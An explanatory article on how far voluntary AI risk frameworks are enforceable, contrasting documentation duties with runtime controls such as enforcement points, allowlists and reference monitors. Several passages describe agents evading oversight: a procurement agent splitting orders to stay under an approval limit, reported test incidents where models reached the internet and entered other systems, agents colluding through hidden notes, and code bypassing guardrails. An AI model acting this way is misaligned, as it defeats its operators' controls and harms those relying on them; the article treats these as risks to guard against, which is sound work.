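# Enforceability of voluntary AI risk management frameworks: documentation and runtime controls

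## What does it mean to enforce an AI risk framework?

An AI risk framework is published guidance that tells an organisation how to find, record and reduce the risks of the AI systems it builds or uses. One of the best known is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency for measurement and technical standards. It is for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. NIST defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition covers both a bank's credit-scoring program and a chatbot.

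Enforcing a voluntary AI risk framework can mean that a court penalises a company for breaking a rule, or that software blocks an action that would break it. In many disputes about these frameworks, people conflate the two, but a framework can easily be enforceable in one way and not the other.

### Who writes the frameworks, and why many are voluntary

Standards bodies, governments and AI developers all write AI risk frameworks. The most important standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, which together publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how any particular product behaves. ISO is a non-governmental network of national standards bodies, with about 164 member countries in 2012. According to ISO's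 *Consumers and Standards*, a guide from about 2013, experts from industry, government, consumer groups, trade unions and universities can all take part in drafting, and a standard takes about three years on average. The experts work by consensus, which for ISO does not require unanimity, only that no important interest group keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance.

Governments also write frameworks, such as NIST's. Singapore's is newer and narrower. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry, presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses deploying AI agents. AI developers publish company safety frameworks, which are policies that specify the safeguards required for particular model capabilities.

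Standards bodies cannot legislate, so they have little choice but to publish voluntary standards. ISO explains that a standard becomes mandatory only when a regulatory authority uses it as a basis for legislation, and then only in that authority's jurisdiction. NIST's framework is voluntary because Congress required it to be. In a provision that took effect in January 2021, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, Congress told NIST's director to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The same provision forbids the framework to require specific information technology products or services, so NIST could not have made a particular vendor's monitoring software a condition of following it. NIST also wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector, and guidance that has to suit both a hospital and a games studio tends to stay general.

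Sometimes the reason is a political preference for self-regulation. On 29 September 2026 six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", after a run of alarming safety failures. The signatories agreed to internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"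 (SI), which is why several US documents from late 2026 use the terms "SI systems" and "SI agents".

### Five terms and a purchasing department

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) uses the example of a company's procurement agent, software that searches approved vendors' catalogues, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and sends requests for approval. Two of the company's rules are that only approved vendors may receive orders and that a person must approve any purchase above €5,000.

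The software is an AI agent because it carries out a task over several steps using tools, here catalogues, contract files and an ordering system. A chatbot that only answers a question about suppliers is not an agent. An agent usually combines at least one generative model with "scaffolding", the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools and carries out the actions the model selects.

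Documentation means written records of risks, decisions, tests and responsibilities. Here it would include the purchasing policy with its €5,000 limit, the name of the manager who set the limit, and the results of the pre-launch trials.

A runtime control is a technical mechanism that allows, blocks, delays, alters, escalates or records what an AI system does while it operates. One example is a program that holds a €6,000 order drafted by an AI agent until a manager approves it. This program is also a guardrail, which is a runtime control that intervenes. A program that only logged the order would be a runtime control but not a guardrail.

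The hold happens at the enforcement point, where a mechanism intercepts an action and applies a rule before the action takes effect. For the procurement agent, this point would sit between drafting an order and sending it to the vendor. The idea comes from computer security, where NIST's glossary entry *PEP* (short for policy enforcement point) distinguishes the component that decides whether a request may go ahead from the one that carries out the decision. Card payments work in much the same way, with the bank deciding and the shop's terminal completing or refusing the sale.

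Assurance means giving other people justified confidence that a requirement is met. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* traces the word to accountancy and describes the activity as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. For example, an auditor might pick twenty large orders from last year and check the logs for an approval matching each one. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* says firms that develop AI can also do this work, though a customer may reasonably give less weight to a firm's assessment of itself.

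### Two senses of "enforceable"

Legal enforceability is the power of a court, regulator or contract partner to compel an organisation to follow a rule or penalise it for a breach. Technical enforceability is the degree to which a rule can be built into a system so that the system prevents breaches. Legal enforcement acts on people and companies, usually after the event, while technical enforcement acts on the system before or during it.

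The €5,000 rule can be technically enforced without being legally binding, and vice versa. Suppose the company adopts the rule voluntarily and programs its system to hold orders above the limit until a person approves them. No such order goes out without approval, but the company can remove the hold at any time without explaining why to anyone. Suppose instead that a contract with a major customer requires human approval, and the company only sends staff a memo while its agent keeps full access to the ordering system. The customer has a legal claim, but the agent can still send a €50,000 order without approval.

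A legislature can make a voluntary standard legally binding by citing it in law, without changing the standard's text, but this doesn't change what the software can do. To enforce the standard in software, someone has to write a check, connect it to the point where actions leave the system, and block the ways around it.

Crossing the legal question with the technical one gives a grid of four cells, and real instruments occupy all of them.

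The most familiar approach is voluntary guidance that applies only to documentation. In July 2026, NIST released draft guidance and templates for public-facing AI documentation, which no developer has to use. Most of the AI Risk Management Framework's recommendations also fall into this category.

Voluntary guidance can also recommend controls on the running system. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. All ten of its practices are voluntary. It recommends that these organisations restrict an agent's network access, where possible to a strict allowlist (a list of permitted destinations, with everything else blocked), route the remaining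 traffic through a monitored gateway, and build mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. Singapore's guidance is similar. According to Fintech News Singapore, its recommendations include human approval before irreversible actions such as payments, and restriction to whitelisted services.

A legal duty may require only documentation. According to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, developers covered by California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act must disclose how far, if at all, they build on best practices in the industry and on national or international standards. A developer can meet this duty by publishing a document, without changing how its models behave. The EU AI Act, by contrast, includes requirements for the running system. Once its rules for high-risk AI systems apply, providers of those systems must build in automatic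 event logs and a way for a person to interrupt the system.

| | Acts on paper | Acts on the running system |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | NIST's draft templates for public-facing AI documentation | Allowlists and shutdown mechanisms in the practices of NIST, NSA and CISA |
| **Mandatory** | California's duty to disclose the use of recognised standards | The EU AI Act's logging and human-interruption requirements for high-risk systems |

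Whether a framework is voluntary or mandatory is separate from whether it relies on documentation alone or also requires runtime controls. A framework is voluntary if no law obliges an organisation to adopt it, and its adopters may or may not install controls that can stop a system.

Some instruments do not fit in a single category. The White House accord is voluntary but belongs in both columns, since it calls for monitoring models in training and deployment as well as for audits and board reports. Bank supervision is hard to place in either row. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has written a framework for its examiners to use when they evaluate banks' AI, with sections on human-in-the-loop controls and performance monitoring as well as documentation (OCC, 2026). The framework is not a statute, but banks answer to the examiners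 who use it, so it puts more pressure on them than an ISO standard puts on a company that has never adopted it.

### Why agents sharpen the question

When a system produces a single output, such as a credit score, an organisation can do much of its checking beforehand. It tests the system on a large sample of cases, records the error rates, and has someone sign off. This works less well for agents because they act in sequences. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, describe agents as producing trajectories whose effects accumulate over time, so an assessment has to cover whether the system behaved acceptably throughout. Koch adds that an agent may look harmless at each step even though the steps together are unacceptable.

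The procurement agent could easily get around the limit by splitting a purchase. Asked to buy €12,000 worth of laptops quickly, it might place three orders of €4,000 each. Every order is below the limit and goes to an approved vendor, and no person sees any of them. This could happen even though the risk assessment was accurate when the manager signed it and the policy's intent was clear. To catch the split, a control would have to keep a running total across orders while the agent works.

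NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "SI control incident" for the more serious cases, in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator uses to set the scope of a task or keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system. The harm need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and movement of physical machinery. They also advise organisations to design their security on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, which is hard to do in a plan written before the agent starts work.

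Such incidents have already happened. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. These incidents occurred during evaluation, which is supposed to supply the evidence for the pre-release documents.

Koch and Wellbrock call the underlying problem the "governance-to-action closure gap", a mismatch between what governance documents require and where a system can block an action, change it, send it for approval or later prove what happened. They arrived at this idea by comparing 24 sources (fifteen research papers and nine official documents), which they selected for relevance and coded by hand. Their analysis is a reasoned interpretation of a small literature and doesn't measure how common the gap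 is in companies.

### Two intuitions about control

One response is that a rule that cannot stop a system is not a control. Once the money has left the account or the customer data has gone out in an email, the policy that forbade it has made no difference to the outcome. Koch concedes that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its deployed agent lacks meaningful runtime controls, although Koch relied on public descriptions of the ISO standards and did not review them clause by clause. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes a software architecture for agents, classes the NIST and ISO documents as policy and management references that do not specify how a delegation, an action and an audit record interact during execution. That gap supports the paper's case for its own architecture, but the description agrees with what Congress asked NIST to produce.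 *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, concludes that a risk framework for agents has to translate its principles into enforceable mechanisms, including organisational as well as technical ones.

The opposing intuition is that a technical rule is only as good as the human judgement recorded behind it. If somebody carelessly adds a fraudulent firm to a vendor allowlist, the allowlist will pass every order to that firm. Koch notes that neither ISO nor NIST implies a figure like the €5,000 threshold, so someone has to decide how much unsupervised spending the company can bear. If nobody records who decided and why, nobody can tell later whether the limit is out of date or who may change it. Some requirements cannot be coded at all. Koch's imaginary company also wants its ranking of suppliers to be fair, explainable and open to challenge, and there is no sound way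 to turn that into a yes-or-no check before each action.

The first side worries that nothing will apply a good rule, the second that a machine will faithfully apply a bad one. The first worry is more pressing when an action is fast and irreversible, because no later review can recover the loss. But the first side's definition of control leaves out too much. People can decide months before launch that an agent will have no payment credentials, or that the company will not deploy it, and such a decision prevents more than a filter would. Koch makes the related point that runtime filtering alone usually cannot make an agent safe if its designers gave it broad access to tools.

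The second intuition is wrong if it means that the record is itself the safeguard. NIST, NSA and CISA ask, in a single practice, for both a control policy that sets out the intended response to defined scenarios and the infrastructure to enforce it automatically. The infrastructure needs a policy to apply, and if nothing enforces that policy automatically, a person has to notice what the agent is doing and intervene in time.

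## What do the main voluntary frameworks ask organisations to do?

The two best-known frameworks, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, mainly cover how an organisation makes and records its decisions. Newer guidance from US security agencies and Singapore deals more directly with systems while they run.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST developed its framework over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government. The first part explains how to think about AI risk and names the characteristics of a trustworthy system, which include safety, reliability, privacy and fairness. The second part, also published online as NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists the outcomes an organisation should achieve. It has four functions (GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE), which divide into 19 categories and then 72 subcategories. Each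 subcategory describes an outcome, usually in a sentence or two.

GOVERN covers the whole organisation, including its policies, responsibilities, training and dealings with suppliers. A company with a procurement agent would list the agent in an inventory of its AI systems, make executives responsible for decisions about the risks, and plan how to retire the agent safely.

MAP establishes the context of a particular system. The company would write down what the agent is for, whom it could affect, what harm its errors might cause and how much risk the company will tolerate. It could express that tolerance as a limit on unsupervised spending, such as €5,000. After this stage, NIST expects an organisation to know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

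MEASURE covers testing, before deployment and regularly afterwards. The company might test how often its agent picks an unapproved vendor, whether it leaks contract data and whether it treats some suppliers unfairly. Under MANAGE, the company acts on the results by deciding whether to launch the agent, which risks to deal with first and how to respond when something goes wrong. NIST expects most users to start with GOVERN, continue with MAP, and then repeat the process as the system and its uses change.

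### No minimum set

NIST states that organisations may apply all 72 subcategories of the Core or select those that suit their needs and resources. It also states that the Core is not a checklist. A companion Playbook suggests practical steps, which are also optional.

This flexibility makes it hard to say what "following the framework" means. NIST sets no minimum level of adoption, so a company that has adopted eight subcategories and one that has adopted all 72 can both truthfully say they use it. A customer who wanted to hold a supplier to the framework would have to write the chosen subcategories into the contract.

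NIST published *AI RMF 1.0* before anyone had shown that the framework works. The framework leaves evaluations of its effectiveness, including ways to measure improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems, to "future NIST activities". In the meantime, it encourages users to check periodically whether it has improved their risk management. Most of the benefits NIST expects are organisational, such as clearer documentation, explicit decisions about whether to deploy a system, and better information sharing. The missing evaluations matter because a company could gain all of these benefits without its AI systems behaving any better.

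### Counting the subcategories

Just over half of the 72 subcategories call for organisations to document something. This count excludes subcategories that only mention documents. MANAGE 1.2, for example, is excluded because it calls for organisations to prioritise the treatment of "documented AI risks", which assumes a record exists without calling for one.

Far fewer items concern the system in operation. This category covers any item that asks the organisation to monitor, override or stop a system or its components during use, or to make sure the system can fail safely.

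| Function | Subcategories | Ask for documentation | Concern the system in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| MAP | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| MEASURE | 22 | 15 | 2 |
| MANAGE | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **72** | **37** | **6** |

One item, MANAGE 3.1, is in both columns because it covers both monitoring the risks of third-party resources and documenting the controls organisations apply. The 30 items in neither column, 16 of which belong to GOVERN, cover matters such as policies, roles, training and consultation.

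MAP 1.5, a typical documentation item, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A company could satisfy it with a single page that records the €5,000 limit and the reasons for it. The clearest provision for stopping a system is MANAGE 2.4, which calls for mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" when their performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use.

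Even MANAGE 2.4 does not ask for an enforcement point, because it concerns systems that have already performed badly. If the procurement agent split a purchase to stay under its limit, the money would be spent before anyone had a reason to switch the agent off. NIST also does not specify how quickly the mechanism must work or whether a person or a program should trigger it, so a manager who can phone the IT department to have the agent's account closed arguably has such a mechanism.

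The other five operational items mostly concern monitoring. MEASURE 2.4 asks organisations to monitor a system's functionality and behaviour in production, and MANAGE 3.1 and 3.2 extend monitoring to third-party resources and pre-trained models. MANAGE 4.1 asks them to implement their post-deployment monitoring plans, including ways to appeal against or override the system. MEASURE 2.6, the most demanding of the five, asks them to demonstrate that a system is safe before deployment and that it can fail safely, and to use safety metrics that reflect real-time monitoring and response times for failures.

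Other counting rules would give somewhat different totals. Counting the six GOVERN items that call for policies, which are usually written down, and the one that calls for an inventory would raise the documentation total to 44. Adding MANAGE 2.2, on sustaining the value of deployed systems, and MEASURE 3.1, on tracking risks from their actual performance, would raise the operational total to eight. With either change, documentation items would still far outnumber operational ones.

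The number of items does not measure their importance. Building a reliable way to deactivate a system may take more work than producing ten of the written records. NIST argues that documentation can enhance transparency, improve human review and strengthen accountability. But an organisation could adopt most of the 72 subcategories without changing its software, and because it can choose which ones to adopt, it may leave out MANAGE 2.4 altogether.

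### Revision and profiles

NIST is now revising the framework. According to the online edition of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House instructed NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This most directly affects GOVERN 3, the category on workforce diversity, and does not affect any of the six operational items, though NIST could make wider changes. In August 2026 NIST's website still described the new version as in progress, and an anonymous reference page from May, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, noted that NIST had announced no timetable for a draft. *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that NIST updated the day after President Trump's renaming order, still listed the framework under its original name.

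NIST also adapts the framework to particular uses through profiles, which it defines as implementations of the functions, categories and subcategories for a specific setting or application. The Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, identifies risks that are specific to, or worse in, systems that produce text, images and other content, and proposes actions to manage them. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a second profile, which is intended to guide critical infrastructure operators towards specific practices for AI-enabled capabilities. A profile can be more concrete than the framework, but it is equally voluntary, and users still select the actions that fit their own goals and priorities.

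### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI. Adopting it is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to conform has to meet every requirement in its main clauses, which leaves adopters less choice than NIST's framework does.

These requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same outline as ISO's standards for quality management and information security. They describe a cycle:

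- **Clause 4, context:** The organisation works out who has an interest in its use of AI, and decides which activities its management system will cover.
- **Clause 5, leadership:** Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- **Clause 6, planning:** The organisation assesses its AI risks, decides how to treat them, and assesses what its systems could do to individuals, groups and society.
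- **Clause 7, support:** It provides the resources, competent staff and document control that the plans need.
- **Clause 8, operation:** It carries out the plans and repeats the assessments at planned intervals or after significant changes.
- **Clause 9, performance evaluation:** It measures results, audits itself and has top management review the findings.
- **Clause 10, improvement:** It corrects failures and deals with their causes.

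Under clause 4 of ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation decides the scope of its AI management system. A company could therefore build a conforming management system around its customer-service chatbot and leave out its procurement agent. A customer who hears that the company conforms to the standard needs to ask which AI systems are covered.

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine headings: AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. "Control" has a broader meaning here than in "runtime control". ISO defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, so a written policy or a reporting procedure counts.

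Two of the 38 controls deal most directly with the running system. Under one, the organisation defines and documents what the system needs to keep operating, including monitoring, repairs and updates. Under the other, it decides when event logging should be on, which has to include at least the time when the system is in use. Logging is a runtime control, but not a guardrail. None of the 38 controls specifically requires a mechanism to block an action or shut a system down.

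Organisations do not have to adopt every control in Annex A. After assessing its risks, an organisation determines which controls it needs and compares them with Annex A to check that it has missed nothing necessary. It must then write a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Designated managers must also approve the risk treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

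A runtime control can become part of a management system through the statement of applicability. Suppose the company with the procurement agent decides that overspending is a serious risk. Annex A contains no spending limit, but the company can add its own controls, such as software that holds any order above €5,000. Once it declares that control necessary, it has to implement it and keep evidence that it did. The company might instead decide that a monthly review of orders is enough and have its managers accept the remaining risk. That could also conform to the standard, even though nothing would stop a bad order from being placed.

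An organisation that claims conformity must be able to show written evidence of its scope and AI policy, the results of its risk and impact assessments, its statement of applicability, proof of staff competence, internal audit reports, and records of management reviews, of what went wrong and of how it responded. These records go further than a policy document because they include evidence that people carried out the processes as planned, but they are still mainly evidence about the organisation. Whether an auditor would also find a working control that holds large orders depends on what the organisation chose to include.

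### Ten practices for highly capable agents

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA deals much more directly with software. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for securing sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test models. The guidance followed testing incidents that summer involving Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

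NIST, NSA and CISA arrange their ten practices by the stages of managing an incident.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls<br>2. Get staff and procedures ready |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitors themselves |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
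| Report | 8. Work with affected parties<br>9. Inform the government<br>10. Share information with the public |

The first practice begins with least privilege, the long-established security principle that each user or program gets only the access its task requires. For example, an agent solving a coding problem in a test should not be able to open the company's email. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure (machines that the operator discards after one use) where possible, and limits on communication between agents. Without these limits, Johnson explains, agents could leave notes for one another and collaborate in secret. Operators should also find and restrict other hidden channels, particularly any that would let an agent copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) or run a model without monitoring.

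The network allowlist and monitored gateway apply the same principle to internet access. If an agent tries to reach an address that is not on the list, the connection fails, even if the model has classified the visit as harmless or its environment as a simulation. These controls are outside the model, so they do not depend on its assessment, but they must be configured correctly.

Automated enforcement of the operator's control policy covers more than network access. For example, the policy might require that any attempt to use an unfamiliar password immediately suspends the task. Rapid termination is available for cases the policy did not foresee. The agencies want operators to be able to use it after an actual incident or a near-miss, which is an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident but did not.

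Six of the ten items under this single practice are about restricting what an agent can access or providing ways to stop it. Only six of the 72 items in the AI Risk Management Framework concern systems in operation, and most of those are about monitoring.

The first practice also asks operators to give agents clear instructions on the scope and limits of the task. This is a much weaker control. Instructions restrain an agent only if the model follows them, so they cannot serve as an enforcement point. But they make it easier to establish afterwards that an agent broke the operator's rules and that a control incident took place.

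Some practices concern people and procedures. Operators should set criteria for recognising incidents and scoring their severity, run drills, give affected outsiders a way to report problems, and work with independent auditors. Johnson reports that the guidance also encourages "shut down policies", which govern when a company should take a model or test offline. It calls for executives to be more involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, once they know the relevant risks. These recommendations support the technical ones, because a shutdown mechanism is of limited use if nobody knows who may use it.

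Johnson writes that the guidance cautions developers against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test. But Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this because of the volume of data. Human reviewers could hardly read all of it, so following the guidance would probably mean combining AI monitors with fixed technical limits and human checks on selected cases.

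The practices leave several important details open. The agencies ask for mechanisms that work "rapidly" but give no maximum time, and they ask organisations to score the severity of incidents but list severity scores as an area for future work. The intended audience is also somewhat unclear. The document is mainly for those who train or test highly capable agents, but NSA's announcement (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use such systems to adopt it. A company with a simple procurement agent would find some of the advice excessive, such as the measures against copying model weights, and some directly useful, such as least privilege.

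More detailed guidance may follow. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The planned work includes updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility when an AI system causes such an incident.

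### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's guidance addresses a wider range of businesses. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, developed the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which builds on a general AI framework from 2020, as MDDI notes. It applies to all organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, whether they built or bought them, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework is therefore meant for companies like the one with the procurement agent.

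Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI asks organisations to do four things, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). They should assess and bound the risks beforehand, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls and processes, and enable end users to act responsibly. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* adds that bounding the risks includes limiting an agent's powers, that the framework places human accountability at critical points, that the technical controls and processes apply throughout the agent's life cycle, and that enabling end users relies on transparency and training.

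For the procurement agent, setting limits might mean letting it read supplier catalogues and draft orders but denying it access to payroll. A critical point would be just before it commits the company to a large payment, which fits the recommendation that a human approve irreversible actions first. These measures combine documentation with runtime controls more closely than NIST's 72 subcategories do. A manager decides what the agent may do, and an engineer then sets its permissions to match.

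The framework is voluntary, so ignoring its advice breaks no rule. But Conventus Law notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, so a company may still have to answer for an agent's unauthorised purchase.

### NIST's security drafts

NIST is also working on more specific security guidance for AI, through two projects that build on its existing cybersecurity publications.

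The first is the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework is a separate voluntary guide to managing cybersecurity risks, now in version 2.0. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published on 16 December 2025, has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and countering attacks that use AI. Only the first is mainly about controlling an organisation's own AI systems. The other two concern defence against outsiders, so the profile covers only part of what an organisation would need to keep an agent within its limits.

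The comment period on the profile closed on 30 January 2026, and in May the anonymous reference page still listed the next draft as an item to watch. KPMG (2026) notes that NIST envisages organisations using the profile together with the Cybersecurity Framework and the AI Risk Management Framework. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to treat the profile as a benchmark for diligence.

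The second project is the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. It builds on Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies already have to use for their information systems. An overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system. The AI overlays are meant to cover generative, predictive and agentic systems, including single agents and groups of agents that work together.

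The overlays could make NIST's voluntary AI guidance apply much more directly to running systems, because many entries in the catalogue are already technical. The entry on access enforcement requires a system to apply approved permissions whenever a user or program requests a resource. Others cover least privilege, monitoring traffic at network boundaries, and event logging. An overlay for agents would have to specify how these apply when a program chooses its own next request. In May 2026, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* listed the overlays for generative and agentic AI as unscheduled but likely in the second half of the year.

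Organisations can already use the catalogue's general controls for their agents, as they would for any other software. A finished overlay would give them a common selection of these controls, which a customer could name in a contract and an assessor could test against.

### The frameworks compared

Of the documents in the table, only ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard against which an independent body can certify an organisation.

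| Framework | Issued by | What it asks for on paper | What it asks for at runtime | Certifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST, January 2023; under revision | Records of purposes, risks, tolerances, tests and responses, in 37 of 72 subcategories | Mostly monitoring; a means to deactivate systems that perform badly | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, December 2023 | AI policy, risk and impact assessments, statement of applicability, audit and review records | Monitoring and event logs unless the organisation justifies leaving them out; any further controls it declares necessary | Yes |
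| Key practices for training and evaluation | NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Control policy, severity criteria, incident evidence and reports | Least privilege, network allowlists, monitoring, automated enforcement, rapid termination | No |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | IMDA, Singapore, January 2026 | Risk assessment, allocation of responsibility, information for users | Limits on agents' powers and access, human approval before irreversible actions | No |
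| Cyber AI Profile | NIST, preliminary draft of December 2025 | AI priorities within a cybersecurity programme | Security of AI components, with the choice of mechanism left to the organisation | No |
| Control overlays (COSAiS) | NIST, in development | A tailored selection of security controls for each type of AI system | Technical controls from the existing catalogue, such as access enforcement and logging | No |

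## How does a control act on an AI system while it runs?

The frameworks that recommend runtime controls mostly leave the engineering to the organisation. Approval gates, spending limits and access checks still work in much the same way, which the example of a single refund can illustrate.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a shop's AI customer-service agent can read orders, write to customers and issue refunds of up to €200 without approval. A customer writes that a €400 coffee machine arrived broken, and the agent decides to refund the full price.

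The language model inside the agent cannot move money itself. It produces a tool call, which is structured text that names the refund tool and gives the order number, the amount and a reason. Ordinary software around the model reads this text and would normally call the payment system. Koch puts the enforcement point between the tool call and the payment system.

The enforcement point holds the call and sends a query to a separate policy component. The query identifies the agent, the action, the amount and the order. Where possible, these facts should come from the shop's own records. If the agent itself reported how much it had already refunded on the order, a mistaken or manipulated agent could understate the amount and exceed the limit.

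The policy component compares €400 with the €200 limit and returns one of four decisions.

| Decision | What the enforcement point does | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Passes the call to the payment system | Confirmation of a €400 refund |
| Deny | Discards the call | An error message, with or without the reason |
| Escalate | Holds the call and notifies a supervisor | A notice that the refund is pending, then the result |
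| Rewrite | Changes the amount to €200 and passes the call on | Confirmation of a €200 refund |

This shop's rule is to escalate, so the supervisor looks at the order and the customer's photographs and approves the refund. The enforcement point checks that the amount and order number still match what the supervisor approved, then releases the call. The agent receives a payment reference and writes to the customer.

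The log entry should show who requested what and when, which version of the rule applied, what the policy component decided, and who approved any exception. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes also storing the agent's earlier steps and any shared information that the rule used. An auditor could then recompute the decision instead of relying on the recorded result.

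A control's reply to the agent affects what the agent does next. If the control changes the amount of a €400 refund but replies only "refund successful", the agent might tell the customer to expect €400. If the control denies the refund, the agent might try two refunds of €200, or a €400 voucher if no rule covers vouchers. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents towards paths nobody anticipated.

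The shop also has to decide what happens if the policy component stops responding. The enforcement point can "fail open" and let refunds through unchecked, or "fail closed" and block them. Kaptein and colleagues regard failing closed as the only acceptable default where regulation requires a guarantee. Failing closed would annoy some of the shop's customers during an outage.

### The reference monitor

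The design goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did little against a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. The study proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do.

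Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The shop could fail to meet each of these requirements in an ordinary way. If the agent can edit the file that contains the €200 limit, the check is not tamper-proof. If the agent also has a password for the payment provider's website, it can issue refunds there without invoking the check. And if the limit depends on thousands of lines of code with special cases for particular products and customers, nobody can be sure what it will allow.

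Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the machine suspended this check whenever the operating system was working on the user's behalf. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson also rejected attempted break-ins as a substitute for verification, because a failed attempt does not show that the system is secure.

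Many agent guardrails fail the first requirement because they run inside the agent's own program. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to write code could, in principle, write code that bypasses these guardrails. They also object that the organisation cannot audit or update the guardrails separately from the agent.

### Separating the decision from its enforcement

Access-control standards divide the monitor's work between the enforcement point and a separate policy decision point, which returns "permit" or "deny". XACML, a standard for writing access rules, and NIST's guidance on zero trust both use this division. Zero trust is a security approach that does not trust users or devices just because of their location on a network. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that NIST will apply its zero trust guidance in its project on agent identity. AuthZEN is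 a standard interface through which software from different suppliers can query an external decision point.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* extends the division to a whole agent system. One layer, or "plane" in the proposal, determines what should happen and under whose authority, and another coordinates the approved work.

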